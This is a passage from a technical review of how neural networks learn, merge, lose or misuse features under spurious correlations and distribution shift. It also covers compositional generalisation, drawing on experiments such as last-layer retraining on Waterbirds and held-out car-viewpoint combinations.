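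People also merge parts that they never see separately. Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *A rational model of the effects of distributional information on feature learning*, ran four experiments in which people saw the same four objects among different sets of other objects. People treated whole objects as features when the parts always varied together, but treated each part as a feature when the parts varied independently. The difference also affected how they generalised to new objects.

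Austerweil and Griffiths compare these judgments with a statistical model that can use any number of features but incurs a penalty for each one. When parts always occur together, representing them as one feature incurs a smaller penalty. A wheel-plus-window detector is therefore a reasonable result of training on streets where wheels and windows always occur together. People would still say that a car has wheels and windows, because they have seen bicycles and houses and know what wheels are for, but the network lacks that information.

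## When a distribution shifts, are features merged, missing or misused?

A network trained on streets where wheels and windows always occur together can fail on a bicycle, which has wheels but no windows, for three reasons. The hidden layer may have merged the two parts and contain only their sum. Wheels may be missing from the layer because windows alone were enough to fit the labels. Or the layer may contain both parts separately, but the readout misuses them, for instance by giving all its weight to windows.

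To tell these faults apart, researchers freeze the representation, retrain only the readout on data in which the correlation is broken, and measure how much accuracy returns. Suppose the new data contain equal numbers of photographs with only wheels, only windows, both, and neither, and the new readout is trained to detect wheels.

| What the hidden layer contains | Best accuracy of a new readout | Diagnosis |
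|---|---|---|
| Wheels and windows separately | 100% | Misused |
| Only their sum | 75% | Merged |
| Only windows | 50% | Missing |

If the layer contains only the sum, wheels alone and windows alone produce the same activity, so a readout that gets one of them right gets the other wrong. In real results, a score of 75% isn't enough to show that the features are merged, because a noisy wheel detector could also score 75%. But a noisy detector makes mistakes on all four kinds of photograph, whereas the merged layer causes mistakes only on photographs with exactly one of the two parts.

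Most of the experiments use a core feature, which determines the label everywhere, and a second feature that is only sometimes linked to the label. This link is called a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. The experimenters group the images by label and spurious feature, then report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the network does worst.

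### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on several datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The two groups with mismatched backgrounds have only 184 and 56 images.

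A ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% after further training on Waterbirds. This rose to 93.7% when the backgrounds of the test images were replaced with plain grey. A network trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but a misleading background often had more influence than the bird on the final answer.

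Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the readout and trained a new one on balanced data from the validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of the original training. They used every example from the smallest group and the same number from each other group, repeated this with ten random selections, and averaged the resulting weights. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, blond men make up about 1% of the images. If the validation set has the same proportions, a balanced selection from its four groups uses only about 4% of it.

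The table compares the new readout with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the error in the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset and spurious feature | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new readout | Worst group, group DRO | Overall accuracy, ordinary training and new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% and 94.2% |
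| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% and 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, whether two sentences contradict or imply each other: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% and 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments: mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% and 87.2% |

The new readout did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets and made up three quarters of the difference on MultiNLI. Overall accuracy fell because it was measured with the original group proportions, under which the spurious feature is still useful.

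Group DRO might still learn a better representation than ordinary training. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by giving new readouts to networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was originally 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new readouts, it was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points once both had new readouts. Architecture and pretraining affected the quality of the representation more than the training method did.

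Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about images from different sources, or domains. They trained a ResNet-50 on several domains, froze its representation, and trained a linear readout on examples from those domains and from one left out of the network's training. They call this "cheating", because in practice nobody would have labelled examples from the new domain. The readout did 10 to 15 percentage points better than the best existing methods and usually came close to a whole network trained on all the domains. On a few domains it was still about 5 points behind.

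A readout trained in the same way on the original pretrained network did not reliably do well, so the result depended on what the network had learned from the training domains, not just on having a very large number of hidden units to choose from. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ordinary training may already learn sufficient features, and that finding a readout that works in new domains is harder.

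Their method rescales each domain's representation so that every direction has the same variance, then trains one readout for all the domains. In the earlier regression with A and B, this kind of rescaling would make the difference as quick to learn as the sum. The method matched or outperformed previous ones without using labels from the new domain.

### Where a new readout falls short

Retraining the readout can't restore information that the network discards before its last hidden layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. Some features were apparently present in earlier layers but missing, or harder to read, in the last one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious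 Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining, including on medical data, and found that the new readouts could still rely on spurious features.

In another example, Kirichenko and colleagues used images in which texture and shape conflict, such as a picture with the outline of one object and the surface of another. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its readout on images with their usual textures removed raised this to 34.0%, but a whole network trained on those images reached 81.4%. Most of that improvement therefore required changes below the readout. When the training set also included ordinary images, the gap between the two methods was much smaller: a new readout reached 30.6% and a new network reached 34.7%.

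The quality of the representation also varies with the strength of the correlation. In experiments with small digit classifiers, *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) found that worst-group accuracy was higher when the representation depended more on the digit and less on the spurious feature. This is compatible with misuse by the readout, because a feature can account for little of a layer's activity and still be easy to read, as in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. The method in *Correct-N-Contrast* changes the representation itself. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it scored 88.5% on Waterbirds, which was worse than a new readout, and 88.8% on CelebA, which was about the same.

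### Does a successful probe prove separate detectors?

A new readout is a linear probe, so it can succeed even if the network has no separate detector for each feature. It would succeed, for example, with the earlier units that output $2a+b$ and $a+2b$. Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that a representation can be sufficient without corresponding to meaningful features.

A probe can even read a feature that the network had no reason to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. They trained a network from random weights on the top halves alone, then trained a probe on its features to classify the bottom halves. The probe distinguished 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy and coats from dresses with 92.1%, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. Strokes and edges learned from 0s and 1s are probably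 useful for other simple shapes. Probe accuracy of 92% on 7s and 9s is therefore no evidence that a network learned anything about the bottom halves from being trained on them.

An untrained network is a useful control for the same reason. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that, for images of coloured, textured shapes, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network could read colour perfectly, and shape and texture better than chance. A probe shows that training created a feature only if it does better on the trained network than on such controls.

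Some additional evidence suggests that the Waterbirds networks processed birds and backgrounds separately. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a network the bird alone, the background alone and the complete image. The score for a class on the complete image was close to the sum of its scores on the two parts. A unit that responded only to a particular bird on a particular background would break this pattern if it had much influence on the answer. But a linear unit that outputs $a+b$ also fits the pattern, so the result rules out strong interactions but not every form of merging.

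### Which of two predictive features does a network keep?

The argument that features go missing began with networks that seemed to ignore any that were hard to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Every 0 was above a car and every 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They trained four standard image networks and then shuffled one half of the test images at a time. Shuffling the digits cut the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not change their predictions. Yet one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

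A feature counts as simpler here if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify with it. With a linear feature, one class lies above a threshold and the other below it. With a slab feature, the classes alternate as the feature's value increases. In the simplest case, the feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1, equally often, for the other.

They prove that a network with one layer of ReLU units learns the linear feature and leaves its weights on the slab feature almost unchanged. In a rough calculation where the linear feature $x_1$ equals the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, the average of $y x_1$ is 1. For the slab feature $x_2$, the average of $y x_2$ is 0, because the values −1 and 1 cancel. The first training steps therefore mostly increase the weight on $x_1$. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the score for the correct class reaches 1. When $x_1$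 has brought every example to that score, the network has no error left from which to learn $x_2$.

The preference persisted even when it made the network less accurate. In one dataset, the linear feature allowed 95% accuracy, while each of many slab features allowed 100%. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100%, but networks trained on all the features relied on the linear one and stayed at about 95%. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training made them use the slab features.

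But shuffling only tests which features affect the answer, so it can't distinguish missing features from misused ones. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the stacked-image experiment with a new readout. When the top half always matched the label, the original networks got every image in the worst group wrong, but new readouts reached 99% on 7s and 9s, compared with 92.5% for the control network. On cars and trucks, new readouts did about as well as the control, so this test gave no evidence that the network had learned to tell the two apart. When the top half matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the images, new readouts were nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks.

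A second experiment shows the change more gradually. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted handwritten digits into five classes and gave each class its own colour.

| Training images with the colour of their class | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new readout |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

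A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. At 95% correlation, nearly all the failure came from the readout. At 100%, the new readout still recovered most of the lost accuracy, but some information about digit shape was missing or no longer linearly readable. A few exceptions in the training data were enough for the network to learn digit shapes well, but far too few to make its readout rely on those shapes.

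Hermann and Lampinen used probes to test what a network's hidden layers contained. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network favoured shape. In both cases, the network favoured the feature that had been easier to read before training.

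They also varied the correlation between the feature that determined the label and a second feature. The second feature was about equally hard to read at every correlation except the highest, and usually no easier to read than in the untrained network. If training merged correlated features, it should have become easier to read as the correlation rose, as the weight on B does in the regression. These networks mostly suppressed the redundant feature and did not merge it with the useful one.

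Some features were missing even though they predicted the label. In a task with 32 binary inputs, the hard feature was whether two of the inputs differed, and it agreed with the label in 90% of examples. When an easy feature agreed with the label in 80% of examples, the network relied more on the easy feature. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Probes could still read the value of a single input with about 80% accuracy, so the layer had kept some information about individual inputs but not about whether the two differed.

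These results are compatible with the success of last-layer retraining. A network pretrained on photographs can already partly represent birds and hair colour, whereas networks had to learn the hard binary feature from scratch. All these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks much smaller than current ones, so the percentages may not carry over, but the controls apply to a network of any size.

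### Mixing in features that don't predict the label

Co-occurrence and shared labels both explain merging by some relation between features that the training data contain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, describe a form of merging that needs neither. In their model, the features are perpendicular vectors $m_j$, and an input with label $y=\pm1$ is

$$x = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{background}} z_j\,m_j .$$

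The strengths $z_j$ are independent of one another and lie between 0 and 1 during training. The core features change sign with the label. The background features don't depend on the label, so a network could ignore them without losing accuracy.

A small version shows why a ReLU network learns them anyway. Take one core feature with a strength of 1 and two background features with an average strength of ½. Early in training, a unit with a positive readout weight comes to respond mainly to inputs labelled +1. Each training step then adds a multiple of the average of those inputs,

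$$m_{\text{core}} + \tfrac12 m_1 + \tfrac12 m_2 ,$$

so the unit's weights include the background. A unit without the ReLU would also learn from inputs labelled −1, and the step would subtract their average, $-m_{\text{core}} + \tfrac12 m_1 + \tfrac12 m_2$. The background would cancel, leaving $2m_{\text{core}}$.

This is essentially the same training step that produced feature averaging, but in that case each feature also predicted the label. Here the background only has to be present, on average, in the inputs that activate the unit. If background strengths averaged zero, their contributions would mostly cancel.

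The mixture does no harm until the background changes. With weights equal to the average above, the unit's response to an input labelled +1 is 1.5 when both background strengths are ½, 0.5 when they are −½, and 0 when they are −1. The response of the corresponding unit for the other class falls in the same way. At −½, the small responses still distinguish the classes, so a new readout could recover the label. At −1, both units respond with 0 to both classes, so no readout could recover the label, even though the core feature has not changed.

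Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer ReLU networks with many features, a fixed readout and weight decay. Training brings the error close to zero on the original distribution, but the error is substantial when the background strengths become negative. Linear networks trained under the same conditions learn almost none of the background. The theorem measures error by the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers with low scores, so it doesn't show how often the network would give a wrong answer.

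The theory grew out of an experiment with real images. Zhang and colleagues started with pretrained "teacher" networks, such as CLIP, whose accuracy holds up unusually well under distribution shift. For each teacher, they trained a "student" of the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's representation of every training image. They then trained linear readouts on both representations, using only ordinary images, and tested the readouts on ordinary and shifted images.

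The students did about as well as their teachers on ordinary images but worse on shifted ones. On five shifted versions of the ImageNet test set, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between conventionally trained networks and the teachers. They closed even less of it on wildlife-camera photographs and on DomainNet, a collection of images from several domains. Spurious correlations in the teacher's representation can't easily explain this, because such correlations should affect teacher and student alike.

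This is good evidence that a suitable training target doesn't guarantee a robust network, but weaker evidence for merging. A student can match its teacher on every training image and still compute its representation from different features, with the difference showing only on new images. It could also lack features that the teacher learned from its much larger and more varied training set. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP remained robust after images similar to the shifted tests were removed from its training set, but the remaining images were presumably still more varied than the student's. Retraining the students' readouts on shifted images would have helped separate these explanations from misuse.

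Other observations fit their account. After training, units in the students were active for a few classes and nearly inactive for most, the asymmetry that the theory requires. These units also distinguished the classes less sharply on shifted images. Zhang and colleagues also added red borders, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10 images, and visualisations of the trained network's features showed clear changes in colour.

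A result from Waterbirds also suggests that removing a spurious correlation from the training data is not enough to make a network robust to new backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey, so the background could not predict anything. Its worst-group accuracy on birds with natural backgrounds was 75.2%, barely above the 73.8% for a network trained with the correlation. The network had no chance to learn to ignore backgrounds from the grey images, so its failure need not come from contamination, but more separate detectors for bird parts would not obviously fix it either.

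Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on varied data makes the representation more linear rather than removing irrelevant features, so that a change in the background no longer deactivates the units that encode the core features. They offer preliminary evidence and leave the proof to future work. If they are right, a robust network could still have units that mix features, as long as a later layer can separate them.

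### Features that an output hides

The diagnosis for a feature can also change as training continues. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026), using a small autoencoder that compressed 16 independent features into four hidden dimensions. They gave two of the features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. After training the network to reproduce all 16, they trained it to keep its output for B near zero while still reproducing the others.

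With the encoder frozen, suppression reduced the chance that an input with B gets a higher output for B than an input without it to 0.505, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Restoring only the bias of B's output to its value before suppression raised this chance to 0.815. The weights still carried a signal for B, but the new bias had pushed it below the point where the ReLU responds. Even with the bias restored, the output detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms.

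Part of B could not be recovered because the hidden layer had merged it with A. The layer represented the two features in opposite directions, which preserved only the difference between their strengths. An input with A at 0.3 and B at 0 produces the same contribution as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no readout could recover B correctly for both.

A larger output alone does not show that a feature has returned. When Samanta and colleagues removed the sign of the hidden signal instead of restoring the bias, the output for B increased, but mostly on inputs without B, and the score fell to 0.159. The same problem can arise in last-layer retraining, where a new readout that predicts "waterbird" more often would improve accuracy on waterbirds over land without using any more information about birds.

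The result changed when the encoder could learn too. Its weights for B shrank from a length of 0.2 to about 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The score of a linear probe on the hidden layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511. B's weights shrank just as much when Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, without suppressing B's, because B interfered with those outputs without helping to predict them. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its weights stayed the same.

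B was now missing according to the linear test, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. Its score fell to 0.50 when Samanta and colleagues added noise one tenth as large as the original hidden activity. The layer still contained some information about B, but too weakly to survive a small amount of noise. The experiment used known, independent features in a very small network, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models trained to forget something behave the same way.

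## Can networks handle familiar features in new combinations?

Most of the shifts in the last section left at least a few examples of every combination in the training data. In a stricter test, researchers leave some combinations out of training and then test the network on those. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020), a convolutional network (CNN) has to name both the model of a car and the direction it is viewed from. Suppose the training images fill three of the four cells in this grid.

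| Car | Seen from the front | Seen from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Thunderbird | Training | Test |
| Mitsubishi Lancer | Training | Training |

If the network has learned one unit for each trained combination, it will have trouble with a Thunderbird seen from the side. This image shares its model with one trained combination and its viewpoint with another, so it partly activates both units, and the network has no good basis for choosing between "Thunderbird" and "Lancer". The problem disappears if the network represents each image as the sum of one vector for the model and another for the viewpoint. Its representation $r$ of the new combination is then

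$$r(\text{Thunderbird, side}) = r(\text{Thunderbird, front}) + r(\text{Lancer, side}) - r(\text{Lancer, front}).$$

If a linear readout for "Thunderbird" gives the trained view of the Thunderbird a score of 1 and both views of the Lancer a score of 0, it must give the new combination a score of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. Success on held-out combinations is therefore a sign that the network has learned the two features separately.

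Without the Lancer seen from the front, model and viewpoint would always occur together in training, so the data couldn't be used to separate them.

A network can also handle new combinations without learning separate features. If it has learned from Thunderbirds at 40 and 60 degrees, it may recognise one at 50 degrees because the image resembles both. Some architectures also discard information about a feature by design. Pooling, for example, averages a layer's activity over the whole image, so the result depends less on an object's position. Failure doesn't prove that a network lacks separate features either, because the readout can misuse features that the hidden layer keeps separate.

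### Cars and toys from new viewpoints

Madan and colleagues ran this test on four main datasets. They trained the networks from random weights, so no earlier training could have included the held-out combinations.

| Dataset | Categories | Viewpoints | Combinations | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M: photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 types of vehicle | 6 directions | 36 | 70,000 |
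| Biased-Cars: realistic computer-generated street scenes | 5 car models | 5 ranges of 18 degrees | 25 | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position: handwritten digits | 9 digits | 9 positions | 81 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale: handwritten digits | 9 digits | 9 sizes | 81 | 54,000 |

They held out one combination from every row and column of each grid (five of the 25 for the cars). They then trained networks on increasing shares of the remaining combinations. The total number of images stayed the same, so a network trained on more combinations had fewer images of each. On all four datasets, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as networks trained on more combinations. Accuracy on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat, because each category and viewpoint now looked more varied.

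Madan and colleagues tested whether more combinations helped only by including viewpoints closer to the held-out ones. They started with the closest viewpoints and then added more and more distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose. Similar viewpoints may explain some of the initial accuracy, but they can't easily explain the improvement.

Madan and colleagues also compared two ways of building the network. A shared network uses the same convolutional layers to identify both the category and the viewpoint, and divides only at the end. The alternative is to train a separate network for each task. Across five types of convolutional network, the shared network did equally well or slightly better on trained combinations, but the separate networks did much better on held-out ones. When the researchers split a network partway through, its accuracy on held-out combinations fell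 as the two tasks shared more layers. *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports the same effect.

Two narrow, separate networks did much better on the held-out cars than a very wide shared network, even though they had one eighth as many units in total. The advantage of separate networks therefore didn't come from having more units.

Madan and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to name the car can discard the viewpoint, whereas shared layers have to preserve both. The training data may also offer a shortcut. If each viewpoint occurs with only two of the five car models, knowing the viewpoint rules out the other three. A shared network has to compute the viewpoint anyway, so its readout for the car model can easily use it. If this shortcut is the cause, the features may be separate in the shared layers, and retraining the readout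 on all the combinations would recover much of the accuracy.

### Selective and invariant units

Using two networks doesn't guarantee separate features, because a network trained only to name cars could still have a unit for "Thunderbird from the front". To look for such units, Madan and colleagues measured each unit's average activity for every cell of the grid, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit's selectivity compares its average activity for its preferred category, $\hat a$, with its average activity for the other categories, $\bar a$:

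$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}.$$

Its invariance, $I$, is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity across viewpoints for the preferred category. The specialisation score is $\sqrt{S\,I}$. They calculated the same scores for viewpoints and classed each unit as a category or viewpoint unit according to which selectivity was higher. The scores for three idealised units, on a grid of five cars and five viewpoints, are as follows.

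| Unit responds to | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Thunderbird from any viewpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A Thunderbird from the front only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thunderbirds and front views, half as strongly to either alone as to both | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The second unit is perfectly selective for the Thunderbird but useless for recognising one from the side. The third is equivalent to the wheel-plus-window unit and scores 0.60, so a moderately high score is compatible with merging.

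In the last convolutional layer, the median specialisation score rose with the number of trained combinations and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Accuracy on held-out combinations followed the same patterns. In the shared networks, about half the units were category units and half were viewpoint units, so the two groups emerged even though these networks weren't divided by task.

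This supports the view that separate detectors help with new combinations, but the evidence is correlational. Greater variety in training could improve both specialisation and accuracy without one causing the other. A stronger test would change the units' specialisation while keeping the training data and architecture the same.

Architecture alone can also determine the result. On MNIST-Position, a network without the invariance provided by its final pooling step could no longer recognise digits in held-out positions better than chance, even with varied training data.

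### Blurred faces and rotated faces

The same method works for features such as blur that apply to a whole image. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise people in photographs or objects in ImageNet. Some categories appeared in both original and transformed images, such as blurred or rotated ones, while the others appeared only in original images. The researchers then tested the networks on transformed images of those other categories.

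When the training data included transformed images of very few categories, the networks recognised transformed images of those categories almost perfectly, but mostly mistook transformed images of other categories for one of these few. The networks had learned the transformation as part of a category's identity, because the two always occurred together. For example, a network trained with blurred images of only one person's face would tend to give that person's name to any blurred face.

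As more categories appeared transformed in training, accuracy on transformed images of the other categories improved. Transforming an image also changed the activity of individual units less, about equally for categories that had and had not appeared transformed in training. Across transformations and datasets, greater invariance in the units was associated with higher accuracy on the held-out combinations. But networks did not need this invariance to recognise transformed images of categories they had seen transformed in training. A network can therefore perform well on every trained combination without representing the category and the transformation separately.

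The benefit of variety was large for blurring and other filters, but invariance increased only about half as much for geometric changes. For rotation, accuracy on the held-out categories rose by only a few percent, and some units responded mainly to rotated images while others responded mainly to upright ones. Jang and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges an object's parts, and feed-forward networks have difficulty relating parts that are far apart.

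Variety also helped more quickly with faces than with ImageNet objects, so the share of combinations in the grid that a network needs can't be fixed. Faces have a common layout, which may make it easier for a network to apply what it learns about blur from some faces to others.

### When separate features are not enough

If separate features were enough for new combinations, networks with more disentangled representations should do better on them. Some early results suggested that they do. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), an autoencoder was trained on handwritten digits without certain combinations of digit and stroke width or character width, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, and it could still reconstruct them. But the experiment didn't compare networks with different degrees of disentanglement.

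In *The role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues made that comparison with several kinds of variational autoencoder. One dataset contained simple white figures that varied in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In the easier test, they divided each feature's values into three groups and left one of the resulting 243 combinations out of training, such as small ellipses near one corner within a certain range of rotations. In the harder test, they left out all squares in the right half of the image, about a sixth of the dataset. The networks still trained on squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

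All the networks passed the easier test and failed the harder one, regardless of how disentangled their representations were. But they failed in different ways. Given a square on the right, the more entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there during training.

None of these networks had learned a perfectly disentangled representation, so Montero and colleagues (2021) also trained a decoder that received the true value of every feature as its input. Even with perfectly separate features, this decoder could not combine "square" with "right", so better separation in the hidden layer can't fix the problem.

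The sum that solved the car example fails when applied directly to pixels. It would compute a square on the right as a square on the left, plus an ellipse on the right, minus an ellipse on the left. This produces an image with parts of two shapes on the left and an ellipse on the right. Shape and position interact in the pixels, so the decoder has to learn how to draw each shape at each position. Training on squares on the left and ellipses on the right doesn't ensure that it draws squares correctly on the right.

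The encoder can fail as well. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained networks to combine features from two images, such as the shape from one and the position and rotation from the other. The resulting representations were very disentangled, typically scoring above 0.95. But the encoder often represented held-out combinations incorrectly, placing them close to combinations it had seen. For held-out squares on the right, the output usually had the correct position but the wrong shape.

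A high disentanglement score on trained combinations therefore doesn't guarantee that the features remain separate for new ones. The networks in the 2022 experiments might have failed because their features were not separate for the new combinations. But that can't explain why the decoder with perfect inputs failed, so its failure is stronger evidence that separation isn't sufficient.

These results don't contradict the car experiments. Drawing every pixel of a new combination is harder than naming its features, and a classifier can ignore interactions that a decoder has to reproduce. The experiments by Montero and colleagues also covered only unsupervised networks and networks that represent objects in separate slots, as *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out. But *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes interactions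 as a case where existing approaches are known to struggle.

### More images or more combinations?

Large networks might overcome these problems by training on more data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examined this with pairs of features, such as colour and shape. Each feature has $n$ possible values, and each value appears in training with $k$ different values of the other feature. With ten colours, ten shapes and $k = 2$, for example, the network trains on 20 of the 100 combinations.

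In a basic test with $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, networks trained from random weights reached nearly 100% accuracy on trained combinations. On new combinations, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by around 78%. Accuracy fell much less for at least one feature in each dataset, from 3% for the orientation of simple shapes to 17% for the colour of objects. A network can therefore recognise one feature of a new combination while getting the other wrong. The accuracies on new combinations are slightly inflated, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best point in training by measuring accuracy on the test combinations.

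Even with training sets four times as large (30,000 images for two datasets and up to 120,000 for two others), accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on new combinations. But this experiment used $k = 1$, so each colour always appeared with the same shape, and no number of images could have separated the two. Repeating it with $k = 2$ would be a fairer test of whether more images help.

The car experiments provide better evidence on this point. Madan and colleagues chose the size of each training set by adding images until accuracy on held-out combinations stopped improving. Training on more combinations then improved that accuracy further, without any additional images.

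Uselis and colleagues also found that training on more combinations changed the representation. They tested whether a linear probe trained on examples of all the combinations could read each feature, and used $R^2$ to measure how closely an image's representation matched a sum of one vector per feature.

| Share of combinations in training | Linear probe trained on all combinations | Structure of the representation | Network's accuracy on new combinations |
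|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Features entangled | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | Sums begin to fit | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | Sums fit well, $R^2$ above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, a probe can read both features perfectly, but the network still gets many new combinations wrong. The hidden layer contains the information, but the network's own readout doesn't use it correctly. The probe was trained on examples of every combination, which gives it an advantage over a readout trained on only some of them. If the representation is additive, the readout doesn't need the missing examples, because its scores for new combinations follow from its scores for trained ones, as in the car example.

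Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is exactly additive and its feature vectors are as independent as possible, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear readout that is correct on every combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. The sums depend on only 19 independent vectors, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves every sum unchanged. Twenty combinations can determine these 19 vectors if shared colours and shapes link all the combinations together. If five colours appeared only with five shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, the readout could still confuse a group of colours with a group of shapes.

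In theory, 20% of the combinations are enough in this example, but the trained networks became reliable only above about 75%. The theorem assumes that the additive representation already exists, whereas the networks had to learn it from the same limited combinations. The networks seem to have needed most of the variety in their training data to learn the representation rather than the readout.

### Large pretrained networks

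Pretraining on a large and varied collection might already have produced an additive representation. Uselis and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks, one pretrained with ImageNet labels and the other pretrained without labels using a method called DINO. They also tested two larger networks, CLIP and DINOv2 (which learns from images alone). For each feature value, they estimated a vector from two combinations that included it, then used these vectors to classify new combinations.

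On every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one feature. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. But no network was perfect on everything, so their representations were only partly additive.

In a second test, they trained small classifiers on the frozen representations, using some combinations of features and holding out others. All the pretrained networks did better than a ResNet-50 trained from random weights, and all improved when the classifier's training set included more combinations. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for varied combinations in the training set but did not remove it.

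Success is harder to interpret for pretrained networks, because the combinations held out from the classifier may have appeared in pretraining. However, Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, and found that most pairs never occurred. Plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. CLIP dates from 2021, so these accuracies may understate what newer networks can do. But a larger collection will also have gaps if it mostly repeats common pairs.

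### Variety and architecture

Of the factors in these experiments, the variety of combinations in training has the most consistent effect. Training on more combinations helped shared and separate networks, all five types of convolutional network, and classifiers trained on pretrained representations. In contrast, replacing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a quite different architecture, didn't improve the results of Uselis and colleagues. The car experiments show that variety helps even without more images.

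Architecture also affects how much a network can learn from a given set of combinations, and sometimes whether it can use them at all. With the same training combinations, separate networks did much better than shared ones, and pooling was necessary for recognising digits in new positions. Rotation remained difficult even when many categories appeared rotated in training.

High accuracy is also weaker evidence of separate features when training covers nearly the whole grid, because each held-out combination has many close neighbours in the training data. The autoencoders that passed the easier test did so even when their representations were entangled. The additive structure that Uselis and colleagues measured makes similarity to training examples a less likely explanation for their best networks' accuracy. Ruling it out would require holding out a whole region of the grid, as Montero and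 colleagues did with squares on the right.

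## Would separate features transfer better?

Suppose someone reuses the street network to recognise bicycles and has only a few hundred photographs for the new task. The argument that separate features would help has four steps:

1. Training on street photographs merged wheels and windows in the hidden layer.
2. Recognising bicycles requires wheels without windows.
3. The merged detector responds equally to wheels alone and to windows alone, so a new readout can't tell a bicycle from a shop front.
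4. The network therefore has to learn a wheel detector from the bicycle photographs, which takes more examples than reusing one.

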